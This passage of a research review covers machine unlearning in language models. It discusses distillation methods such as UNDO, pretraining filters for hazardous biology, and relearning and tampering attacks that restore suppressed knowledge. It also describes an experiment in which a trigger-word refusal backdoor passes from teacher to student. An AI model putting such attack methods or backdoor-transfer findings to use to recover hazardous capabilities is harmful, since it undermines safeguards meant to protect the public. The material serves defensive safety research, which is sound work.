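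*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have very different internal representations even when the KL divergence between them is arbitrarily small, and it finds such differences in real image classifiers. A near-zero loss therefore gives little assurance about the student's internal representations.

Even two networks with identical outputs can differ in how easily they relearn. Imagine a network whose output is a(x) + g · c(x), where a(x) handles English, c(x) computes good predictions for Korean, and g is a single weight. If g is zero, the network's outputs on every input are the same as those of a network without c(x). Fine-tuning on Korean only has to raise g in the first network, but it has to build c(x) from nothing in the second. Real networks are unlikely to have a single weight that controls Korean this way, but Lee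 and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model with this weakness.

The match also covers only the kinds of text used in distillation. The student that started from the reference model might still reveal some Korean when asked to translate, or in a conversation unlike the web documents. If so, it was never fully equivalent to the oracle, and a broader set of prompts might have exposed the difference. But the relearning text came from the same source as the text on which the outputs matched, so someone who compared the two models on the kind of text an attacker would use would have seen almost no difference.

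A more serious objection is that one student had more total training. The student that started from the reference model had been through pretraining and then distillation, while the other had only distillation. In arithmetic, that is up to 2,000 steps against 1,000. Perhaps a network with more training adapts faster to any material, whether or not it has seen that material before.

The language setting partly answers this objection. There, the student that started from random weights trained on roughly twice as much text as the oracle, and the two still relearned at about the same rate. But neither had been through two successive training runs. A better control would be a student that starts from a model pretrained on English and, say, Finnish, and then copies the same oracle. If it learned Korean as slowly as the oracle, the extra training could not be the cause. Lee and colleagues don't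 report such a control. The extra training seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, because Korean pretraining would help much more directly with Korean, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes.

Scale is another limit, since the models are tiny by current standards. The forgotten language also made up half of the reference model's pretraining data, whereas hazardous biology is a small fraction of a real corpus. A whole language is a broader target than a set of facts, and may leave more structure behind. Deeb and Roger did recover most of the unlearned facts from an 8-billion-weight model, so fast recovery isn't unique to small models. But nobody has shown the same result at that size with a real oracle and closely matched outputs.

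The essay goes further and suggests that probably no efficient method can robustly remove a capability after training. One experiment can't establish that. It shows that matching outputs is not enough to remove a capability robustly, even with a perfect teacher and a long training run, but it doesn't rule out methods that change weights or activations directly. The student that started from random weights succeeded with a perfect teacher, so the experiment also doesn't show how good the teacher has to be. Lee and colleagues went on to test unlearned teachers and students that started from partly noised weights.

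### Output equivalence as a definition of unlearning

The standard formal definition of unlearning is about weights. Georgiev and colleagues give it as

U(A(S), F) =ᵈ A(S \ F)

A is the training procedure, S the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. The symbol =ᵈ means the two sides have the same probability distribution, so unlearning must produce each possible set of weights as often as retraining without F would. This is a very strong condition. A relearning attack takes weights as its input, so if the weights have the same distribution, the results of any attack do too. A looser version allows a small, bounded difference between the weight distributions, and the same bound applies to the difference between the distributions of attack results.

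Nobody can check this for a large network, because it means comparing distributions over millions or billions of weights, so researchers test outputs instead. Georgiev and colleagues' own measure compares the outputs of unlearned models with those of retrained ones, and they describe a score of zero as perfect unlearning. But matching outputs don't provide the same guarantee about relearning, because models with equal outputs can have different weights, and the attacker trains the weights.

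Some definitions make the substitution themselves. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts a model as equivalent to a retrained one if their predictions on a test set differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing a behaviour. For removing a behaviour, it requires that the model predict the examples no better than one that never learned the concept. The student that started from the reference model comes close to meeting both conditions before an attack. After a short attack, it predicts Korean much better than an oracle given the same fine-tuning.

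The same problem affects rankings of unlearning methods. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares methods by their KL divergence from a retrained oracle. On TOFU, gradient ascent and NPO score between 0.7 and 1.2, while methods designed to restore the oracle's predictions score about 0.1. The lower scores reflect a real improvement in how the unmodified model behaves, but Lee and colleagues' fast-relearning student would also do very well on such a measure, so a good rank is not evidence of tamper resistance.

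There is a theoretical reason to expect more from output matching. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) repeatedly estimates the oracle's outputs and trains a model towards each new estimate. It proves that the model converges to the oracle in a linearized setting, where small changes in the weights change the outputs proportionally. Lee and colleagues trained their students for much longer than this approximation can be trusted to hold, and the student that started from the reference model clearly still differed from the oracle in some way that matters to an attacker.

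Other researchers have responded by asking for more than matching outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) calls agreement with a retrained model's outputs "output forgetting", and separately tests whether the internal representations also resemble those of retrained models. *Position* (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, judged by an explicit measure of distance from a retrained model. Lee and colleagues' result shows that the choice of measure matters a lot, since their student is very close to the oracle in its outputs but far from it in how fast it relearns.

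*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that closeness to a retrained model's weights is a poor guide to behaviour, because very different weights can give the same outputs and small changes in weights can alter outputs a great deal. It also argues that a retrained model may not behave as intended, and concludes that developers should aim to control outputs directly. This is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, because its users only see outputs. For a developer who publishes the weights, a more useful criterion is whether the unlearned model still matches an oracle after the same relearning attacks on both. The result still depends on which attacks have been tried, and a model that matches the oracle is only as resistant as the oracle. In the arithmetic setting, such a model could still get half the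 multiplication and division problems right after 500 steps of relearning.

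## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh or partly noised student

The oracle experiment suggested a practical method. A student that starts from random weights learns only from its teacher's predictions, so it may be enough for the teacher to predict as if it lacked the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, which still holds the ability in its weights.

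### Unlearn-and-Distill

In the method, called Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer first suppresses the ability in the reference model with a standard unlearning method. This requires only a small labelled sample, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language setting. The developer then trains a new model of the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities on the pretraining text. The loss is the forward KL divergence, as before. Nobody has to label the pretraining text or remove the unwanted material, so half of the text in the language setting is still Korean.

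Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU. In the language setting, maximum entropy raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that spread its probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.45, so this teacher's predictions on Korean contain almost no information about the next token. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss to 35.1, so that teacher typically gave the correct token a probability below one in a thousand trillion. Both methods raised the English loss only slightly, from 4.94 to 4.99 and 5.08.

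They then ran the same relearning attacks as in the oracle experiment on each teacher, its student and the oracle. The teachers recovered the forgotten ability quickly. Their students took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. This held for both the worst case over learning rates and the average. A student reproduces its teacher's behaviour, so the two are close to a matched pair. The main difference is that the teacher once learned Korean or multiplication from real examples and the student never did.

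The exception was RMU in arithmetic. Its student resisted relearning more than its teacher did, but much less than the students of the other two methods. The RMU teacher answered 62% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the maximum entropy teacher. Other learning rates didn't help. A gentler RMU run scored 76% on addition and subtraction but still 23% on multiplication and division.

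Lee and colleagues attribute the weak student to this poor balance between forgetting and utility. The leftover multiplication ability seems a more likely cause, since there is no obvious reason why a student that adds badly would relearn multiplication sooner. RMU also did the most damage in the language setting, where every run raised the English loss to at least 5.46, yet they single out only the arithmetic student as weak. But one poor teacher is limited evidence for a general rule, especially as RMU and maximum entropy differ in much more than their scores.

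### What a teacher's predictions give away

In a post about the paper, Lee and colleagues compare the student to someone whose algebra teacher pretends not to know algebra. The teacher's knowledge doesn't help the student if it never appears in the lessons. The mechanism is fairly clear in the language setting, where the maximum entropy teacher gives nearly the same flat prediction whatever the Korean text says. The student only has to recognise Korean to copy this behaviour, and never has to learn which Korean word follows which.

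The first author's later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, gives a more speculative version of this explanation. Networks tend to interpolate within the range of their training data, so if the teacher's outputs show only the wanted behaviour, the student learns to cover only that range and would have to extrapolate beyond it to reach the hidden ability.

This explanation depends on the wanted and unwanted material being easy to separate, and the method failed in at least one case where they weren't. In a test on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Lee and colleagues made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it into a small student, which remained vulnerable to relearning attacks. Stories with trees are otherwise similar to stories without them, so the teacher's predictions on ordinary stories may have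 given the student most of what it needed to tell stories with trees.

A related experiment supports that reading. It left the teacher's ability intact and removed the unwanted material from the distillation text instead. In the TinyStories setting the student still learned the unwanted ability, while in the language setting, where English and Korean look nothing alike, removing the Korean worked. One of the researchers gives the example of a company with two data centres in different places, one of them secret. Someone deletes every sentence about the secret site but keeps a harmless sentence about the other one. A teacher that knows both sites gives both place names a high probability when it reaches the name in that sentence, and a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities learns both locations.

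*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found a similar leak. Students learned information the teacher had memorised, even though the relevant examples were not in their own training data, because the teacher's probabilities for other examples contained that information. Most of the experiments used simple networks, but the effect also appeared in a language model trained on synthetic data.

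Hazardous biology probably has more in common with the trees than with Korean, since it shares its vocabulary and many of its facts with ordinary biology. A teacher could score 25% on WMDP while its predictions on a harmless virology paper still contained useful information about the forgotten subject. The forget score wouldn't detect this, because it only covers questions about that subject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a student may be able to rebuild an ability from a teacher that never displays it. They expect that developers can suppress real abilities strongly enough to prevent this, but the language and arithmetic settings are too easy a test to confirm it.

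A commenter on the post questioned whether the method is really different from filtering the data. The commenter thought that an RMU model produces noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise predicts much as it did before, so distilling it would amount to filtering with a built-in classifier, and a developer could train a separate classifier on the same small labelled sample. One of the team replied that small changes in the predictions on harmless text are probably important too, but that they hadn't tested this. If the commenter is right, needing only a small labelled sample is less of an advantage than it seems, because a classifier wouldn't need more labels either.

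### UNDO: starting from damaged weights

Training a fresh student took about as much computation as training an oracle. This surprised the team, because a teacher's full probabilities contain more information than the text alone and should speed up learning. One team member suggests that the distillation settings may have been inefficient, or that the original models had trained so briefly that distillation could save little time.

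To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). Its student starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise like that used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 0.4 of each weight and adds 0.06 times the noise. A weight of 0.05 with a noise value of −0.02 becomes 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0188. If α and β are both 1, the student keeps none of the suppressed model's weights, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

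The damaged model (the student) then learns to reproduce the outputs of the suppressed model (the teacher). Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's utility score or after one pass over the pretraining data, whichever comes first.

To measure robustness, Lee and colleagues compare the student's performance P after relearning with that of two other models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

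A value of 0 means the student is no more resistant than the suppressed model, and a value of 1 means it matches the oracle. For example, if an attack brought the suppressed model to 80% on multiplication, the oracle to 50% and the student to 65%, the student's robustness would be 0.5.

The experiments covered values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β at 0.1, a maximum entropy teacher and five random seeds. More damage made the student more resistant, but repairing it took more training. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. In the arithmetic setting, a meaningful gain required an α of at least 0.55. Changing β had much less effect. Noise at a tenth or even a twentieth of the usual scale typically worked as well as full-strength noise, or better.

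At its strongest setting, UNDO matched an oracle's robustness while using 60–80% as much computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. With less computation, it was much less robust. The commenter pointed out that 50% robustness took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch, and had hoped for almost complete robustness at 1%. The team replied that the attack was very strong and that more efficient distillation might reduce the computation needed.

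The saving may also be smaller than the 60–80% figure implies. Lee and colleagues measure computation in training steps, but distillation also requires the teacher to process every batch. Running a model forward takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of a full training step. If the batches are the same size and the teacher is as large as the student, 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the arithmetic. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for a developer who already planned to do so, the extra computation is mainly the unlearning step.

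The stopping rule keeps the student's utility close to the suppressed model's, but not necessarily to the reference model's. In arithmetic, the maximum entropy teacher scored 79.5% on addition and subtraction. A student that stopped at 95% of this would score about 75.5%, 12 points below the reference model. Two thirds of that loss comes from unlearning and the rest from stopping early. The student's clean scores are therefore close enough to its teacher's to compare the two, but a user would notice the difference from the original model.

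Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with several other methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. These included RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on its outputs. Both weakened considerably under the 500-step attack. Another method unlearned by distillation without first damaging the weights. UNDO with α = 0.6 combined utility and resistance better than any of them, which suggests that distillation isn't enough when the student keeps its old weights intact.

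### The WMDP test

Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test of UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They suppressed the knowledge with maximum entropy or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0.

With β at zero, this version adds no noise and only shrinks every weight to three quarters of its value. This destroys no information, since anyone could restore the suppressed model by dividing every weight by 0.75. Any lasting removal must therefore happen during distillation, as the weights move to new values that reproduce the teacher's outputs. Distillation was very short in this test, which limited how far the weights could move.

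Lee and colleagues tested seven attack settings, each at several learning rates. The settings differed in their mixture of forgotten and retained text, their use of question-and-answer format and their passage length, and some also involved shrinking the weights slightly before relearning. Lee and colleagues scored each method by the most successful attack against it and averaged the results over four seeds. UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods and both subjects.

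However, the students were also less capable, with MMLU accuracy 4.88% lower on average. Lee and colleagues found that other methods reached a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU accuracy. UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but it lacked the clear lead it had in the small settings.

They blame the short distillation. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, whereas they distilled on 300 million, 0.015% as many. They also lacked the original training data, so they used a mixture of educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic chat data. In the small settings, repairing the damage from α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same proportions of Gemma's data would be 400–700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used.

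More damage gave worse results at this budget. In one set of runs, MMLU fell from 55% for the original model to 49% with α = 0.25 and 37% with α = 0.35. With α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, the student scored 25%, no better than guessing.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Longer distillation should restore more utility, but it would also give the student more time to learn whatever the teacher's predictions reveal about the unwanted subject, and they could reveal more in biology than in the language setting. The lower MMLU score also makes the slower relearning harder to interpret, since a damaged model might learn any biology more slowly. A fair comparison would need an UNDO model and an unlearned model with the same MMLU score, both tested against an oracle for WMDP.

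The essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* is more cautious than the paper. It argues that enough damage is necessary for robust unlearning but doesn't guarantee it, and that the amount needed probably depends on the model's size, its training time and the ability being unlearned. A setting that worked on a smaller model may not work on a larger one, so a developer would have to test each UNDO model with relearning attacks.

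### Whether a student can inherit hidden traits

Distillation is a less reliable way to remove an ability if a student can inherit properties that its teacher's outputs don't visibly show, as happens in subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, a teacher told to love cats writes sequences of random-looking numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This effect requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. The essay takes that requirement as support for Unlearn-and-Distill, because a fresh student shares no starting weights with its teacher.

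*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a reason why the starting weights should matter. The trait changes the teacher's numbers through particular internal structures, and a student can only learn the trait from those numbers if it has the same structures. An UNDO student with α = 0.25 keeps three quarters of every weight, so it may well have them. This would make UNDO riskier than a fresh start, particularly at low values of α. A theorem shows that a student's updates move it towards its teacher when both start from the same weights, but *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem only covers the first step of training near that starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving the same way over a long distillation run.

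Some recent experiments suggest the risk from this kind of transfer is small. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the size of the added LoRA weights. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows, and a preference for cats passed most strongly to a Qwen model at rank 8, while a preference for eagles did so at rank 64. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it tended to disappear when the instructions at the start of the test differed from those in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models when all the weights were trained.

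However, the students in these experiments learned from text the teacher had written, while Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO use the teacher's full probabilities. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave each teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it refuse any request containing certain trigger words. They then distilled each teacher into students using ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor. The figures show how often each student refused when a test prompt contained the trigger.

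| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | After learning from the teacher's text | After learning from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The backdoor often passed to students trained on the teacher's probabilities, but hardly ever to those trained on its text. Some of the students that acquired it were a different size from their teacher and can't have started from the same weights, so different starting weights don't fully protect a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities. These students were all pretrained models from the same family as their teacher, though, so the result may not apply to a student with random weights. The trigger also consisted of common words such as "name"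 and "many", so some ordinary instructions would have contained part of it, and the teacher's probabilities may have shifted slightly towards refusal each time.

Mansurov and colleagues also report that knowledge of a benchmark can pass from teacher to student through number sequences alone, but this evidence is weaker. They fine-tuned a teacher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On a 198-question subset, its Qwen3-0.6B student scored 29.8%, while a student whose teacher lacked this fine-tuning scored 28.3%, a difference of three answers. On ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, the gap for Qwen3-0.6B was 8.9 points, but Gemma students gained almost nothing from the numbers.

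The amount of data could also matter. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that more examples from a teacher made its hidden trait easier to detect in the student, although the signal was noisier when teacher and student came from different model families. Unlearn-and-Distill uses as much text as pretraining does, so even a faint trace in the teacher's predictions would recur many times.

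A suppressed ability differs from the traits in these studies, which the teacher shows when prompted. A teacher with a preference for cats expresses it when asked, and a teacher with a backdoor refuses when the trigger appears. An unlearned teacher suppresses its ability even on text about the forgotten subject, and the student learns from that text too. The studies show that a teacher's probabilities can pass on more than the text suggests, but they don't show that a suppressed ability would pass to a fresh student. The TinyStories result is more direct evidence that a suppressed ability can pass to one.

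If a trait passes to a student, it may be removable afterwards. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train a student on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a weight change that all the datasets produce. Removing that change suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance, and they didn't need to know the trait in advance. A suppressed ability might not leave such a consistent change, since it may show up only on text close to the forgotten subject.

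### Distillation that keeps the original weights

Other recent methods use distillation mainly to make unlearning more efficient or more precise. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) builds on the observation that a model can appear to forget a subject when instructed to. The teacher is the original model with such an instruction in front of every question. The student is the same model without the instruction, trained to match the teacher's scores for the teacher's most likely tokens. Training uses 100 to 200 questions on the forgotten subject, without answers, and 100 retain examples.

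With DUET, a user can no longer undo the forgetting by removing or overriding the instruction. Zhong and colleagues report that it resists prompts designed to reverse the unlearning. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images. Its student revealed only slightly more under a reversing prompt, whereas a model that relied on an instruction alone recovered much of what it was meant to forget.

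However, a model's resistance to prompts is weak evidence that it would resist tampering once its weights are open. DUET's student starts with all of the original model's knowledge and learns to imitate a teacher that only behaves as if it had forgotten. The student would probably relearn at least as easily as the one that kept its original weights in the oracle experiment.

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a relearning attack on a distillation method for image-and-text models. Fine-tuning on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 29.3% to 30.6%, and using more of the data raised it further. This is better evidence of robustness than resistance to prompts, but the attack used only forgotten material, and RMU had also looked resistant to that kind of attack on TOFU.

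## Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

Most unlearning studies have no oracle for WMDP because a new pretraining run is expensive. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did several such runs. They filtered hazardous biology out of the training text, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and compared them with an unfiltered model and edited copies of that model. This is a much more realistic test than the one with small oracles for language and arithmetic.

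*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that language models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, so a developer who controls the pretraining text may be able to keep a subject out of the model altogether.

### The filter

The first of the filter's two stages is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to extract candidate terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers.

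A document with two or more of the terms goes to the second stage, a small text classifier called ModernBERT. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is hazardous. They discarded a document if any part of it scored above a threshold. About 92% of pretraining documents pass the blocklist and never reach the classifier, which reduces the computation needed. Building the filter and running both stages on all the training text took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

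The "strong filter" skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of documents in annealing, a final training phase with more scientific and question-and-answer text. The "weak filter" filters pretraining text the same way but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. All the models had the same architecture and training settings. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the data must therefore have caused any difference between the filtered and unfiltered models.

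On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much weaker filter, which discarded a flagged document only if the classifier put the probability that it was hazardous above 50%. This filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. It still achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in the forget score, according to the scores on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model page. The strong filter therefore removed a lot of text that had little to do with WMDP, much of it probably ordinary biology.

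### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two ways of editing the unfiltered model after training. The first, circuit breaking (CB), adds small LoRA weights at six layers and trains them with a two-part loss. One part keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged, and the other turns the activations for hazardous text to right angles with their original direction, which is meant to scramble the information that later layers would get from them. Che and colleagues tested the same technique under the name representation rerouting.

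The second method, CB+LAT, adds latent adversarial training. At each training step, an adversary searches for small changes to the model's activations that make it produce the unwanted answers. The model then trains to withhold those answers despite the changes. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and delicate.

They chose circuit breaking because they considered it the most tamper-resistant method in Che and colleagues' study. But in that study, tampering restored a larger share of the lost accuracy in models trained with representation rerouting than in models trained with RMU. Circuit breaking may therefore be a fairly weak baseline for filtering.

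### Clean scores in two question formats

The general average in this table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
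| CB | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| CB+LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |

The strong-filter and CB+LAT models come closest to a matched pair. They have the same cloze score and differ by 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.9 on the general average. But CB+LAT scores 8 points lower on multiple choice, so whether the two match depends on the question format.

The general average is a noisy measure of utility. The weak filter's lead over the unfiltered model comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which these five models range from 46% to 54%. Scores on MMLU, which is steadier, barely drop with the weak filter and drop 1.7 points with the strong filter.

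The multiple-choice prompt includes all four options, while the cloze prompt includes only the question. For cloze questions, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, adjusts for the answer's length, and marks the question correct if the right answer scores highest. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

A model can answer many multiple-choice questions correctly without having learned the subject. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Three other language models that were given only the options, not the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, and the scores in the table come from the remaining 868. For the cloze test, they removed questions that make sense only alongside their options, such as those with "all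 of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

Some exploitable questions probably remain, since a question stayed in if at least one of the three models got it wrong. This could explain why the filtered models score about 35% on multiple choice but close to 25% on cloze questions. They lack the facts but can still rule out some options by comparing them. A CB model scrambles its activations when it detects the subject, so it may be unable to do even that. If so, the 8-point gap doesn't mean that the filtered model has more knowledge of hazardous biology.

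Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores either. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 blocklist-screened multiple-choice documents. Both models improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them didn't change.

The cloze format also has a weakness, because its scores fall in a narrow range. The unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room to measure an attack's effect. These models are also fairly weak, and the unfiltered model scores 53% on the full set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But even Llama scores only 46% on cloze questions.

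### What fine-tuning brings back

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for two passes on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set, or about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times per model, twice training all the weights and twice using LoRA, and plotted the average instead of the worst case.

The CB model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training, a recovered share of about 1. The filtered models improved too, but were still noticeably below the unfiltered model after all 10,000 steps. Some improvement was inevitable, because WMDP's questions came from papers in the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training methods do.

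A second attack used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the subject. CB and CB+LAT soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is much stronger evidence of suppression than the first attack. If WikiText had supplied the answers, the filtered models would have improved too, so the answers must already have been in the CB models' weights.

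O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the activations directly, searching for changes that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly. The filtered models resisted the attack on cloze questions, but it worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. They suspect that it strengthened general tricks for answering them, which would fit the explanation for the gap in the clean scores.

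An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), whereas pretraining one model took about 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the exam questions, so it overstates the price of the training text. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

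### Filtered models as a benchmark for removal

Even if nobody intends to release a filtered model, researchers can use it as the oracle against which they judge edited models.

But the filtered models are imperfect oracles. The blocklist missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in its test set and would miss any that avoid its terms, so some hazardous text probably remained in the training data. The filtered models would then relearn the subject faster than a true oracle would, making an edited model look better by comparison.

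Removing so much ordinary biology has the opposite effect. A CB model was trained on that biology but a strongly filtered model was not, so the filtered model has less background knowledge to help it learn from the attack papers, which may explain part of its slow recovery. A fairer benchmark would remove only the hazardous documents. The gentler filter tried to do this, but the model trained with it still scored 29.4% on cloze questions before any attack. This objection applies less to the WikiText result, because a CB model could hardly use its background in biology to learn hazardous facts from unrelated articles.

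There is also a theoretical reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee of slow relearning. Deeb and Roger defined removal as zero shared information between the weights and the removed fact. A perfect filter seems to meet this definition, because the weights can't depend on text that wasn't used in training. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that zero shared information doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

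Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, whose output is a · x. The input x is either −1 or +1, and the answer the model should lack is x itself. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. Now suppose an attacker trains the model on correct answers. The loss is

L(a) = ½ (a − 1)²

At a = 0 its gradient is −1, so a single update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1, and every answer is correct. The input already contained the information the model needed, and only one connection was missing. A filtered language model that knows a lot of ordinary biology might be in a similar position, although it would almost certainly need more than one step to recover.

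Rosati and colleagues then tested the released models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and measured its accuracy on held-out questions. Averaged over three runs, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the strongly filtered one 45.3%, so filtering again appeared to help.

However, many different sets of weights give a network exactly the same outputs, and fine-tuning works faster from some of them than from others. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights in a form that fine-tunes faster, its held-out accuracy after the attack rose from 45.3% to 54.0%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in a form that fine-tunes more slowly lowered its accuracy after the attack from 60.0% to 42.7%. They conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were written.

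The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The filtered model in its faster form still finished 6 points behind the unfiltered model in its ordinary form, although that gap is uncertain with only three runs. An attacker could rewrite either model, so the right comparison is between the fastest form of each. The attack was also far shorter than 10,000 steps, and rewriting a filtered model wouldn't let it learn hazardous biology from WikiText.

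However, the experiment does produce the most closely matched pair so far. Apart from rounding, the unfiltered model and its rewritten copy give the same outputs on every prompt, so no clean score could distinguish them. After the same attack, the original scores 60.0% and the copy 42.7%. The copy still holds everything the original learned, so its resistance can't be evidence that knowledge was removed.

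### Information in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers. Each model answered them twice, once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

The filtered models did little better than guessing when they answered from memory, but they came close to the unfiltered model's score when the prompt included the abstract. The CB models still answered poorly with the abstract, even though it contained the answer. This supports the idea that circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, whether the information comes from its weights or its prompt.

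The two defences therefore complement each other. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to filtered models, the combination resisted attacks that supplied abstracts in the prompt. It also did better against example questions in the prompt and attacks on activations. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and the filtered model can then use the information in the abstracts. No defence withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

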